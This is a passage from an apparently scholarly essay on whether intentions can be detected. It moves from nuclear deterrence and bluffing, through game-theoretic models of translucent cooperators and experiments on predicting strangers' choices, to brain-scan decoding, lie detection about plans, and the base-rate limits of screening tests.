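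The former US national security adviser McGeorge Bundy called this *existential deterrence*, meaning that the weapons' existence deters an attack whatever their owners intend. Suppose that an adversary would gain 1 unit by attacking N and lose 1,000 if N retaliated. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is below about 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that it thinks N is as likely to be sincere as bluffing, and that it has a detector that reports a bluff 99 per cent of the time when N is bluffing and 1 per cent of the time when N is sincere. If the detector reports a bluff, there is still a 1 per cent chance that N means its threat. The expected loss from retaliation is then about 10 units, ten times the possible gain, so the adversary should not attack even though the detector is probably right.

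An adversary may detect a bluff and still not dare to act on that information, which weakens the case for thinking that a nuclear power has to mean its threats. The 11 per cent chance of an attack in the earlier example would require an unusually confident or reckless enemy.

Kavka answers that such an enemy might appear. He accepts that the governments of his day were very cautious about nuclear weapons. But deterrence has to work every time, including against future leaders who may enjoy taking risks and in crises where every alternative looks bleak. If the adversary expects to lose almost everything anyway, retaliation might leave it only 10 units worse off. The same 1 per cent chance that the threat is sincere would then no longer deter it. A country could wait until it faced such a leader before adopting a sterner policy, but Kavka points out how long the Western democracies took to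 recognise the threat from Hitler. Neither he nor Lewis could settle the matter by observation, because when a threat works, nobody can observe whether a weaker one would have worked too.

### What plans reveal

Lewis also warns against inferring a state's intentions from its plans. The United States had plans for "massive attack options", which an adversary might take as proof that it intended to carry them out. Detailed planning was some of the best evidence of the borrower's intentions, but a government employs people to produce plans and would rather have too many options than too few. Lewis supposes that nobody ever meant to follow some of the plans. Those plans also helped to deter adversaries, because anyone could learn of them from published articles and none was marked as being for show.

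Dworkin suggests comparing what two defenders would do if circumstances changed. One has a device that deflects half of the incoming missiles to targets of its choice, and it has chosen enemy cities. The other has a device that can only send half of them back to where they came from, which happens to be near cities. The danger to civilians may be the same, but the first defender's policy needs civilians to be at risk, so if the enemy disperses its population, that defender has to find new ways of threatening them. The second defender only foresees the risk to civilians, and it can leave its device alone if the enemy moves its missiles to a desert.

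Whether a government adjusts its targets when the enemy moves its people is a good test of what its policy aims at, and an adversary could apply it without knowing anyone's private thoughts. The test is less useful for exposing a bluff, because a government that had secretly decided never to fire would also adjust its targets to keep that decision hidden.

### Whose intention is it?

When a state makes a threat, it is also unclear whose mind the spies should investigate. Dworkin describes a nuclear bluff as a policy identical to ordinary deterrence except for a secret decision not to use the weapons. The president knows that she will never give the order, but the missile crews don't. According to Dworkin, McMahan (1985) argues in *Deterrence and Deontology* that people who condemn deterrence because it requires a wrongful intention must condemn bluffing just as strongly, because the president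 makes her subordinates intend to retaliate.

Dworkin answers that the subordinates intend only to obey orders. If he is right, a spy who could read every missile officer's mind would learn nothing about whether the threat was a bluff, because the officers would have the same intention either way. The relevant evidence would be in the minds of one person and perhaps a few advisers.

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 1983 that in long private conversations he had advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances, and that he believed they had accepted his advice. NATO's public position throughout was that it might use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war in Europe. If McNamara was right about the presidents, that threat was partly a bluff, even though the forces and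 plans behind it were real. His account concerns first use, so it doesn't show that either president would have refused to retaliate after a nuclear attack. It is also one participant's recollection of what he believed the presidents had decided, published years later while he was arguing against relying on nuclear weapons.

Britain keeps a written record of such a decision. A new prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each submarine that carries the country's nuclear missiles, with instructions for what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letter stays sealed in a safe on board, and officials destroy it unopened when the prime minister leaves office. Kavka thought a group might be bad at bluffing because it decides things collectively. The British arrangement largely avoids this problem, since a prime minister who writes "do not retaliate" doesn't have to tell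 anyone. A spy who opened the letter would have excellent evidence of what the prime minister wanted when writing it. But the prime minister would probably be dead by the time the instructions mattered, and the commander, who would have to act on them, might disobey.

In such cases it is unclear that any individual's intention is the state's intention. Kavka gives two examples to show how much the two can differ. In the first, every citizen is determined to help people into shelters during an attack, and there are enough shelters, but nobody has organised anything and the result would obviously be chaos. He thinks the nation can't be said to intend to protect its people in this way. In the second, every member of a society secretly opposes retaliation and intends to take no part in it, but wrongly believes that everyone else supports it. If an attack came, enough of them would give in to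 the pressure, or decide that someone else would press the button anyway. Kavka thinks this nation does intend to retaliate, although none of its members do.

Kavka proposes that a group intends to do something in a given event if it has the physical capability, has plans to use it in that event, and would probably carry them out. On this account, a president's secret decision not to retaliate doesn't guarantee that her country is bluffing. If the chain of command would probably break down under attack, and officers would probably fire without her order, the country intends to retaliate even though she doesn't. Kavka uses the same reasoning against leaders who hope to avoid a wrongful intention by putting off the decision until they are attacked.

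One problem with the proposal is that an intention was supposed to settle what an agent will do, and in the second example nobody has settled anything. Kavka's third condition looks more like a forecast of what the society will do. That may be all that matters to an adversary, but it means the best way to detect a state's intention might be to study its command system, since even an infallible brain scan of every citizen in the second example would give the wrong answer.

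### Near certainty between states

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato doubts that great powers can ever be nearly certain of one another's intentions. In "The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers" (*International Security*, winter 2014–15), he argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably shows what it currently intends. Its future intentions are even harder to judge, because leaders change their minds and new leaders replace them. Rosato is mainly concerned with whether a state can trust that another means it no harm. But his reasons also apply to threats, since a government can't directly inspect what a rival's leaders have decided, and the rival has a motive to mislead it.

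Critics, including Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd, reply that states don't need to be nearly certain. They can learn from *costly signals*, actions that a state with one intention would be much more willing to take than a state with another. In December 1988, for example, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000. Suppose a peaceful state would make such a cut 80 per cent of the time and an aggressive one 20 per cent of the time. An observer who had thought the state equally likely to be either should now be 80 per cent confident that it is peaceful. That is well short of near certainty, but it may be enough to justify signing a treaty or making a cut in return.

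Rosato and his critics are partly answering different questions. Even if Rosato is right that certainty is unavailable, his critics can be right that governments may reasonably act without it. How much confidence a government needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An 80 per cent chance of peaceful intentions might justify a troop reduction that can be reversed in a year, but few governments would give up their whole nuclear arsenal at those odds.

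Costly signals are less helpful for exposing a nuclear bluff. Building submarines and keeping them at sea is extremely expensive, but a bluffer needs them as much as a sincere defender does, so the spending is no evidence of sincerity. A more informative signal would be something a bluffer would refuse to do, such as installing a machine that retaliates automatically. Dworkin considers such a device, adapted from Kahn's idea of a doomsday machine that would destroy the earth. A president who had secretly decided never to retaliate would have a strong reason not to build it, because she couldn't stop it if deterrence failed. An adversary who could inspect the machine could be very confident that an attack would bring retaliation. But Kavka points out that the machine has no intentions, and that whoever installs it may intend only to run the risk that it will fire.

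## Judging strangers: agents who can be partly seen through

Two strangers may have only a few minutes to judge each other's intentions, with little to go on except faces, voices and promises. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a man whose car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver and asks her to take him home. He can't pay her now, but he promises her a great reward when they arrive. He is "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him, and he knows this about himself. Once he is home, paying will only cost him money, so he knows that he won't pay. He also can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. The driver doesn't believe him, and he spends the night in the desert.

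Parfit argues that the driver can't simply decide to keep his promise, even though the decision would get him home, because he can't decide to do what he knows he won't do. This is the same weak belief constraint that applied to the toxin contestant. But Kavka stipulated a perfect scanner, whereas the stranger can judge only by the driver's manner, and people vary in how much their manner reveals.

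Suppose the ride is worth $1,000 to the driver and the reward is $200. If the stranger believes a share h of honest promises and a share f of false ones, an honest driver can expect h × $800 and a dishonest one f × $1,000. Honesty pays better when h is more than 1.25 times f. For example, if the stranger believes 60 per cent of honest promises and 40 per cent of false ones, the honest driver can expect $480 and the dishonest one $400. If the stranger can't tell honest drivers from dishonest ones, h equals f, and the dishonest driver does better whenever the stranger is willing to take anyone. But a stranger who distrusts people in general will then take nobody, so an honest driver can also be left stranded because his face is hard to read.

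If the driver has somehow become trustworthy, asking whether it is rational for him to pay on his doorstep raises the same dispute as asking whether it is rational to drink the toxin. Parfit gives an example that counts against Gauthier's side. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, although what he does under its influence isn't. The stranger in the desert can ignore this dispute, because she only needs to know whether the driver is now the sort of man who pays.

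### Gauthier's translucent people

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) models people who are like the driver, except that others can judge how they are disposed to act better than by guessing, but not with certainty. He calls such people *translucent*.

They meet in pairs and play a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. In the model, a player who exploits a cooperative partner gets 1, and the partner gets 0. If both cooperate, they get 2/3 each, and if neither does, they get 1/3 each. Gauthier's two farmers faced a similar problem, except that one of them had to act first.

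A *straightforward maximiser* always takes the gain, whereas a *constrained maximiser* cooperates only with people she takes to be cooperators. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, explains that she estimates how likely her partner is to cooperate, and cooperates only if she can expect to get more by doing so than she would if nobody cooperated. With these payoffs, cooperating brings her 2/3 if her partner cooperates and nothing if he doesn't, so she has to think him more likely than not to cooperate.

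Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, the straightforward maximiser exploits the constrained one with probability q. In every other case neither cooperates, and both get 1/3.

A constrained maximiser therefore starts from 1/3. She gains another 1/3 if she meets one of her own kind and they recognise each other, and loses 1/3 if someone exploits her. She can expect

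1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.

A straightforward maximiser also starts from 1/3 and gains 2/3 when he exploits someone. He can expect

1/3 + 2rq/3.

The constrained maximiser does better when rp is greater than (1 − r)q + 2rq, which simplifies to (1 + r)q. Dividing by rq gives the condition

p/q > (r + 1)/r.

More generally, if mutual cooperation is worth u, mutual non-cooperation is worth v, and the other payoffs are still 1 and 0, the condition is p/q > (1 − v)/(u − v) + (1 − r)v/[r(u − v)]. Setting u at 2/3 and v at 1/3 gives the simpler formula.

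| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | p must be more than this many times q |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2.33 |
| 0.90 | 2.11 |

In Gauthier's illustration, half the population are constrained maximisers, who cooperate in two-thirds of their meetings with each other and avoid exploitation in four-fifths of their meetings with the other type. The ratio of p to q is then 3.33, just over the required 3. A constrained maximiser has an expected payoff of 0.411, compared with 0.400 for a straightforward one, so a fairly modest ability to read people is enough for constrained maximisers to do better. The argument doesn't depend on reputation, because it works even for people who meet only once.

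When cooperators are rare, they need to be much better judges of character, because they have few chances to gain and many chances to be fooled. If people copy whichever type is doing better and p and q stay the same, cooperators above the threshold become more common, which makes it easier for them to stay above it, while cooperators below it become rarer.

The model leaves out accidental exploitation, which Franssen (1994) adds in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*. It can happen when one cooperator recognises another but the other doesn't recognise her. With these payoffs, adding it makes little difference. Suppose each constrained maximiser judges her partner independently, with hit rate h for cooperators and false-alarm rate f for exploiters. A one-sided mistake between two cooperators gives one of them 1 and the other 0, an average of 1/2, which is more than each would get if both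 refused. Working through the cases gives h/f > (r + 1)/r, so the same threshold applies to the detector's ordinary error rates.

Franssen objects, more seriously, that the argument may hold only for a single person joining a population whose members follow fixed rules and do not choose rationally. The formula takes r as given, but if everyone chooses a disposition at once, r depends on their choices. Someone who becomes a constrained maximiser where there are no others gains nothing and may be exploited, so in a population of straightforward maximisers, each member could reason correctly and remain one.

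### Being cooperative and seeming so

In *Deception and Reasons to Be Moral*, Sayre-McCord (1989) objects that the benefits go to people who *seem* cooperative. The stranger gives the driver a lift because she believes he will pay. If he could make her believe it without becoming honest, he would get the ride and keep the $200.

Gauthier had already accepted that pretending is sometimes the best policy, but he denied that it always is, because other people may be too good at detecting it or the strain of keeping it up may be too great. Cooperators also have a strong motive to get better at recognising one another and at making their own honesty visible. So for many people, actually being cooperative is the most reliable way to appear so.

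That reply works well for Parfit's driver, who is hopeless at lying, but it is weaker for a talented liar, because q is an average over all the exploiters. In Gauthier's evenly divided population, the average exploiter gets away with it one time in five. One who succeeds one time in four can expect 0.417, slightly more than the average cooperator. If he were honest instead, and every cooperator he met recognised this and cooperated with him, he could expect 0.467. He would do better than that by exploiting people if he could fool more than two in five of them. Gauthier's argument therefore supports different choices for different people. Skilled liars have the least reason to follow it, and they are the people a stranger most needs to worry about.

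### Signs that are costly to fake

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank tries to explain why good liars haven't driven honest people out. He argues that emotions such as guilt and sympathy make people keep bargains even when nobody would catch them cheating. A person who feels guilty about cheating is a safer partner, so she can get into profitable deals that someone purely self-interested can't. But she gets these deals only if others can tell what she is like. Frank thinks they can, because emotions affect the face, voice and posture in ways that people find hard to control. For example, sadness moves some facial muscles that most people can't move deliberately.

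Frank took the principle from biology. A small toad can't easily produce the deep croak of a large one, so a rival that hears a deep croak in the dark has good evidence that the toad is large. Like the costly signals that states send, such a sign only has to be harder for a faker to give than for an honest sender.

If honest people could read these signs perfectly and without effort, no cheats would be left. Frank uses an example in which reading people takes effort to explain why some survive. Two honest partners get 4 each and two cheats get 2 each, while a cheat who meets a trusting honest person gets 6 and leaves her with 0. An honest person can give up 1 to inspect people carefully enough to find an honest partner, which leaves her with 3. If she doesn't inspect anyone, she can expect 4 times the share of honest people in the population. Inspecting is worthwhile only while that share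 is below three-quarters.

In Frank's model, when fewer than three-quarters of people are honest, the honest ones inspect their partners and avoid the cheats, who have to deal with one another and get only 2. Honest people prosper and become more common. Above three-quarters, they stop inspecting and become easier to fool, so the cheats do well again. The population settles at about three honest people to one cheat. In Gauthier's model, by contrast, p and q are fixed, and whichever type is ahead tends to take over.

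Frank's example assumes that inspection works. If mimics could fool people who inspect them as easily as people who don't, honest people would have no reason to take the trouble to inspect, and the cheats would win. His theory therefore depends on how well ordinary people can predict what a stranger will do.

### Predicting a stranger's choice

Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). They put students who didn't know each other in groups of three and let them talk for half an hour. Each student knew they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. They could discuss the game and make promises, but couldn't enforce them. Each then went to a separate room, decided whether to cooperate with each partner, and predicted what each partner would do. Two cooperators got $2 each and two defectors got $1 each. If only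 one defected, the defector got $3 and the cooperator got nothing. The experimenters arranged the payments so that nobody could work out what another player had done.

Players cooperated 73.7 per cent of the time. When someone predicted that a partner would cooperate, the partner did so 80.7 per cent of the time. When someone predicted defection, the partner defected 56.8 per cent of the time, more than twice the overall defection rate of 26.3 per cent. The researchers calculated that such accuracy would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. The sample was small, with about 200 predictions by about 100 students.

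These results look less impressive when we consider overall accuracy. The predictions were right about 76 per cent of the time, but predicting cooperation every time would have been right about 74 per cent of the time. We can infer from the percentages that players expected cooperation from about 89 per cent of the partners who cooperated, but also from about 60 per cent of those who defected. If we treat choices as a rough guide to intentions, the players had a high hit rate in detecting an intention to cooperate, but also a very high false-alarm rate.

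The dollar payoffs are three times those in Gauthier's example, so his formula applies directly. The ratio of 89 to 60 is about 1.5, but his constrained maximisers need a ratio above 2, however common they are. If these error rates are typical, people read strangers well enough to beat chance but not well enough for Gauthier's argument to work in a game with these payoffs. They might still do well in ordinary life, where they can look for another partner, ask friends, or take longer than half an hour.

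The accuracy may also have come partly from something other than reading faces. Members of a group that got on well may have become more cooperative and more trusting, which would make their predictions come true. Some players may have learned most from whether a partner made a promise. Predictions by the same player, or by players in the same group, are also not fully independent, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent predictions would be.

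In *We Can See Inside* (2016), Adam Sparks, Tyler Burleigh and Pat Barclay ran three new studies in which people met face to face, knowing they would then play a prisoner's dilemma, and predicted one another's choices. They also reanalysed the data from all the replications they could find. Together, the studies supported the original finding that people predict better than chance even when their partners have a motive to deceive them. This makes it less likely that the 1993 result was a fluke, but people could do reliably better than chance and still miss most cheats.

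Other researchers have found less accuracy. Joseph Manson, Matthew Gervais and Michelle Kline, in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (2013), had groups of three students chat without knowing that a prisoner's dilemma would follow. The students couldn't predict one another's choices better than chance, and neither could viewers who watched recordings and knew about the game. Viewers who didn't know about it did better, but were clearly accurate only about people of the opposite sex. David DeSteno and colleagues had reported in 2012 that the combination of crossing the arms, leaning back, and touching the hands and face pointed to a less cooperative partner. Manson and colleagues found that these gestures predicted neither who defected nor whom observers suspected.

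A photograph seems to be even weaker evidence. Bastian Jaeger and colleagues, in *Can People Detect the Trustworthiness of Strangers Based on Their Facial Appearance?* (2022), paid students for judging well. In one study, 131 students decided whether to trust people whose faces they saw, and in another, 266 predicted how trustworthy such people had been. Neither the decisions nor the predictions were related to how the people pictured had behaved, so if honest people do show their honesty, they don't show it in the shape of their faces.

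### An intention or a character?

When observers succeed, they might be detecting a particular decision, such as the driver's decision to pay, or a lasting trait, such as his general honesty. Gauthier and Frank are mainly concerned with lasting dispositions. The experiments offer a way to separate the two. If a person doesn't know that a game is coming, they can't yet have decided how to play it, so observers can learn only about their character.

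Players judged strangers better than chance in the studies by Frank and colleagues and by Sparks and colleagues, where everyone knew about the game, but failed after the small talk that Manson and colleagues recorded. So people may mostly be picking up on a decision, or the promise that expresses it. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the studies also differed in other ways, and talking about the game might reveal traits that small talk doesn't.

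A television game show gives some further support. In *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (2012), Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven asked observers to estimate the chance that each contestant would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played for money. The estimates averaged only 7 percentage points higher for contestants who cooperated than for those who didn't. But the observers could tell truth from lies to some extent when the host asked a contestant directly what she intended to do. They also expected more cooperation from contestants who promised it without being asked, and those contestants did cooperate more often.

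In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2014) model a player who thinks that if she switches to defecting, her partner may notice and respond. This can make it rational for her to cooperate even if she has no lasting disposition to do so. In the 1993 experiment, cooperating cost a player $1 and gave her partner $2. Suppose she thinks her partner plans to cooperate with probability b, and would notice a switch with probability a and defect in return. Switching saves her $1 but costs her $2 with probability ab, so she should cooperate if ab is at least one half. If b is 0.737, a has to be at least 0.68.

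In the experiment, partners expected defection from only about 40 per cent of the people who defected, so a player who knew this wouldn't have been frightened into cooperating. But a player acts on how much she believes her face reveals. In *The Illusion of Transparency* (1998), Gilovich, Kenneth Savitsky and Victoria Medvec had people tell lies to a small audience and estimate how many listeners had spotted them. The liars guessed about half, but only about a quarter had. Someone who overestimates how much she reveals may therefore deal honestly with a partner who couldn't have caught her.

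The stranger in the desert should look for an intention or a character depending on how the driver might fail her. If he might be lying, she needs to read his present intention, and his blush is enough evidence. If he might mean what he says at midnight but feel differently at his own front door, he won't blush, because he isn't lying. She would then have to judge his character by how he treats commitments once he has got what he wanted from them, and a roadside conversation gives her little chance to see that.

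## Brain scans and lie tests: what real detectors achieve

The stranger in the desert had only the driver's manner as evidence. She might have learned more from a brain scan or a carefully planned interview, and researchers have tried both on people who were keeping an intention secret.

### Add or subtract

In *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007) came fairly close to building a simple version of Kavka's scanner. They put eight people in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. At the start of each trial, the subject silently chose whether to add or subtract. After 2.7 to 10.8 seconds, two numbers appeared, followed two seconds later by four possible answers. One was the sum, one was the difference and two were wrong. The researchers inferred the chosen task from the subject's answer.

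The answers appeared in random positions, so nobody could get a particular finger ready during the delay. Earlier experiments had probably picked up the brain preparing a movement. In this one, a program learned the patterns of activity that went with each choice and then classified scans it hadn't seen. Its best results came from a region at the front of the brain, near the midline, where it was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The 71 per cent may be a little too high, since it is the best result from a search across many regions.

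In 2008, Soon, Brass and colleagues, in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, looked for signs of a choice before the person was aware of making it. Subjects watched a stream of letters, pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge, and then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. Activity in two brain regions predicted the choice up to ten seconds before the reported decision, but *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* puts the accuracy of these early predictions at only 55 to 60 per cent. Soon, He and colleagues (2013) later predicted, four seconds ahead, whether subjects would choose to add or subtract. By their own account, the subjects hadn't yet decided at that point, so the brain activity showed at most a leaning, not yet an intention.

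Predicting choices this well may not require a scanner. Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are “Spontaneous Decisions” and “Hidden Intentions”?*, predicted people's choices from their earlier ones about as accurately as the scans had. People are bad at choosing randomly, and someone who has just pressed left is not equally likely to press left or right next. The scans may have picked up only a trace of the previous choice.

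In *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* (2014), Soon, Allefeld and colleagues accepted that the previous choice alone predicted the next one 62 to 64 per cent of the time. But if the scans contained only a trace of the previous choice, they should have revealed that choice better than the upcoming one, and they revealed nothing about it. That is a good answer to the suspicion that the signal was left over from the previous choice. Still, an observer who only recorded past choices would have predicted the next one about as well as an observer with a scanner.

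### Results from 2025 and 2026

It is still hard to detect a free choice with functional MRI. *Neural Mechanisms of Willed Attention Control*, published in December 2025, describes two sets of scans of people who chose whether to attend to the left or the right. The researchers could detect the choice from a single brain region in one set and from three in the other. They had to combine the two sets to detect it at better than chance from every region they had selected.

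The impressive figures come from other methods, mostly for actions that are about to happen. In *NI-ACT* (2026), a program used recordings from a monkey's motor cortex to predict which of seven targets the monkey would reach for. Using only the half-second before the signal to move, the program was right 83.1 per cent of the time, compared with 14.3 per cent by chance. *Mind2Drive* (2026) reports using scalp electrodes to predict what drivers on real roads were about to do. The best program scored 0.905 out of 1 at 400 milliseconds before the action, on a measure that penalises both missed actions and false predictions, and it did almost as well a second before.

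*Anticipation Before Action* (2026) is closer to the toxin contestant's case, because it tests whether someone intends to act at all. People wearing a mixed-reality headset either looked at an object to select it or just looked at it. The best of five programs told the two apart 78.4 per cent of the time on average. The researchers had to tune the programs to each person, and accuracy was much higher for some people than for others.

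Implanted electrodes can now pick up words that people only imagine saying. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reports on four people whom illness or a stroke had left with little or no intelligible speech. When two of them silently said sentences the researchers had set, a decoding program with a vocabulary of 125,000 words got between 26 and 54 per cent of the words wrong. When participants thought freely about something like a favourite film quotation, the output was "largely gibberish".

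Even a perfect version of this device would pick up only the words that the toxin contestant said to herself, not whether she meant them. But Kunz and colleagues also found a difference in brain activity between trying to say a word and only imagining it, which they call a "motor-intent" dimension. It was present even in a participant who could not speak at all, whose attempts looked the same as doing nothing. So a recording can sometimes distinguish trying to speak now from only imagining it, but the contestant's intention would be to act tomorrow afternoon.

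### What a choice between two options leaves out

Every subject in the 2007 experiment was going to do one of the two sums, so the program was never tested on someone with no intention at all, which is what the billionaire needs to detect in a pretender. It was also never tested on anyone who was thinking hard about addition while intending to subtract. A program that detected only thoughts of adding would have scored just as well as one that detected the intention to add.

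The intentions were also unusually trivial. A subject gained nothing by adding rather than subtracting, held the intention for only a few seconds, and had no reason to abandon it. Nothing else in his life depended on it, whereas a borrower's other plans depend on his intention to repay. *The “free will” experiment* (2010), on Why Evolution Is True, quotes Haynes as saying that choices such as which house to buy "aren't decisions that we can implement very well in our brain scanners".

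The neurologist Brad Dickerson asked in ScienceBlog's *I know what you're thinking* whether the predictions would beat chance if there were ten options instead of two. The monkey recordings suggest that predictions can beat chance with seven options, at least for reaching movements and with electrodes in the right place. But those options were still fixed in advance, whereas Doctor X would have to recognise an intention to drink the toxin without first collecting hundreds of examples of the contestant intending to drink it.

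### True and false statements about the future

An interviewer doesn't need a menu of options, because people can describe their plans. The psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Aldert Vrij did much of the early work on whether those descriptions give liars away. What a pretender offers, a purported intention that he lacks, is a *false intention* in the vocabulary of *Do True and False Intentions Differ in Level of Abstraction?*

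In "Lying about Flying" (2011), Vrij, Granhag and two colleagues asked 60 passengers in an airport departure hall to tell the truth or lie about their upcoming trip. The lies were as detailed as the truths but less plausible. Later studies asked people unexpected questions about how they had made their plans. This approach fits Bratman's account of intention well. Someone who really intends to do something has usually worked out how, while a liar may have prepared only the story he expects to tell. In 2013, Granhag, Vrij and colleagues found that truth-tellers gave fuller answers to these questions than liars did.

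The results haven't held up consistently. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, Bogaard, van der Mark and Meijer (2019) had some participants plan to install a virus on a networked computer and others plan to install harmless presentation software. An interviewer stopped both groups on the way. The virus group told a cover story, and their answers were no less plausible or detailed than the honest ones, even when the questions were unexpected.

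In *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions*, Fenn, McGuire and colleagues (2015) asked people to describe their plans backwards, a harder task that is supposed to expose liars. Honest people can find it hard too, and observers misjudged more of the truth-tellers, who looked as if they were struggling.

Another possible clue is whether the person pictured the event while planning it. In *Been there before?*, liars more often denied having done so. According to the same study, a detailed description of the location is not a good reason to trust a statement, since people fill in their pictures of the future from general knowledge. For example, anyone who has been to a few airports can describe checking in at one.

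Lies about intentions may give weaker clues than lies about the past. According to *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*, people imagine past events in more detail than future ones, so even an honest account of a plan may be sketchy. The clues to lies in general are already faint. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, a 2022 review, reports that people detect lies only slightly better than chance and that combining the clues gives at most about 70 per cent accuracy. It also describes a simulation in which worthless clues and a slight preference among journals for positive results produced a literature that looked just like the real one.

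### Knowing about a plan

A *concealed information test* presents people with details, one of which only a guilty person would recognise, and looks for a stronger bodily or brain response to that one, without asking them what they intend. In 2011, John Meixner and Peter Rosenfeld tried this on people who had planned a mock terrorist attack. They measured a brain wave that follows the sight of something familiar or significant. The test identified all 12 planners from their reactions to the place, method and date, and wrongly flagged none of the 12 people who had planned something else. When the researchers did not know the details of the plot beforehand, the test still identified 10 of the 12 planners.

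These results are much better than those from interviews. But the test detects knowledge, and people can know about a plan without intending to carry it out. An informer in the group would react to the date as strongly as the bomber, and so might a plotter who had backed out the day before. The test would be useless for the toxin contestant, because she knows what she is supposed to drink and when, whether or not she intends to drink it.

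Researchers have also looked for differences between states of mind that the criminal law treats as distinct. A person who kills *knowingly* is practically certain that someone will die, while a person who kills *recklessly* is aware of a substantial risk. In Colorado, a knowing killing can bring 16 to 48 years in prison, and a reckless one can bring none. *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain* (Jones, Montague and Yaffe, 2020) cites experiments in which mock jurors confused the two about half the time under some conditions.

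Their team scanned people who were deciding whether to carry a briefcase across an imaginary border. A screen showed one to five briefcases, exactly one of which contained contraband, and the subject would carry one at random. A subject who agreed when there was only one briefcase knew she would be carrying contraband, while one who agreed when there were five took a one-in-five risk. The screen also showed how likely a search was, and subjects could take home between $20 and $80. The researchers found evidence that knowing and reckless choices differ in the brain, though the order in which subjects learned about the two risks mattered.

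The design let the researchers tell what a subject knew from the number of briefcases in front of her, so they didn't have to take her word for it. But both kinds of subject intended to carry the case, so the scan distinguished their beliefs, not their intentions. A belief detector could still be somewhat useful to the billionaire. If it showed that a contestant was sure she wouldn't drink, the weak belief constraint would rule out her intending to drink.

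### When people try to beat the test

The figures so far come mostly from people who were cooperating, or who lied without knowing how the test worked. Inverse's *2 Simple Mental Tricks Helped Liars Beat a Brain-Scanning Lie Detector Test* reports an experiment by Giorgio Ganis and colleagues, in which 20 people in a brain scanner tried to hide that they recognised a particular number. When they tried to defeat the test, its accuracy fell by 20 per cent. The drop was statistically significant only when the researchers analysed selected brain regions, and accuracy was fairly low to begin with when they analysed the whole brain. Ganis said that such tests are normally accurate in the high 80s per cent in the laboratory, and that scans were not reliably better than measuring how much people sweat.

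Brain-wave tests also become less accurate when people are trained to resist them. *Evidence of memory from brain data* gives detection rates of over 90 per cent for people who don't resist and just over 80 per cent for people trained to. The share of guilty people who escape detection, which is the figure that matters most for catching pretenders, therefore roughly doubles, from under 10 per cent to nearly 20.

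Resisting a test doesn't always make it less accurate. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of mental countermeasures on a novel brain‐based feedback concealed information test*, gave people feedback on how well they were hiding what they knew, and measured several brain responses. Resistance weakened one response but not another. Given one person who was hiding something and one who wasn't, the researchers could have used the second response to tell which was which about 86 per cent of the time. Although none of the volunteers in these studies had a million dollars at stake, testers may be able to find signals that are harder to control, at least until people learn to control those too.

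### One sincere claimant in a thousand

Suppose Doctor X builds a far better scanner than any of these. It passes 99.9 per cent of the people who really intend to drink the toxin and only 0.1 per cent of pretenders. Suppose also that one claimant in 1,000 is sincere, which is plausible if Kavka is right about how hard it is to form the intention.

Out of a million claimants, 1,000 are then sincere, and 999 of them pass. The other 999,000 are pretending, and 0.1 per cent of them pass, which is also 999 people. So when the scanner reports a real intention, it is right half the time. In general, with base rate b, hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, the share of passes that are sincere is

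bh / [bh + (1 − b)f].

Raising the hit rate to 100 per cent would let through only one more sincere person, so the reliability of a pass depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. For a pass to be right 99.9 per cent of the time, the test can pass only one pretender for every 999 sincere people it passes. Since there are 999,000 pretenders, the false-alarm rate has to be about one in a million.

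Showing that a scanner is this accurate is a further problem. If its false-alarm rate is f, the probability that it makes no mistakes on n pretenders is (1 − f)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than f, a tester needs about 3/f trials without an error, enough to bring that probability down to 5 per cent. For a rate of one in a million, that means testing about three million pretenders without an error. A single false alarm would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million.

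| False-alarm rate | Passes that are sincere, if half of claimants are | Passes that are sincere, if 1 in 1,000 is | Error-free trials needed to show the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.9% | 1.0% | 29 |
| 1% | 99.0% | 9.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 50.0% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 90.9% | about 30,000 |
| 0.0001% | 99.9999% | 99.9% | about 3 million |

The table assumes a hit rate of 99.9 per cent throughout. If each scan took half an hour, a machine running day and night would need about 170 years to scan three million pretenders. The mock-terrorism test wrongly accused none of 12 innocent people, but by the same reckoning its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22 per cent.

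Low base rates are a problem for real screening programmes too. In 2003, the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical polygraph screening of 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people.

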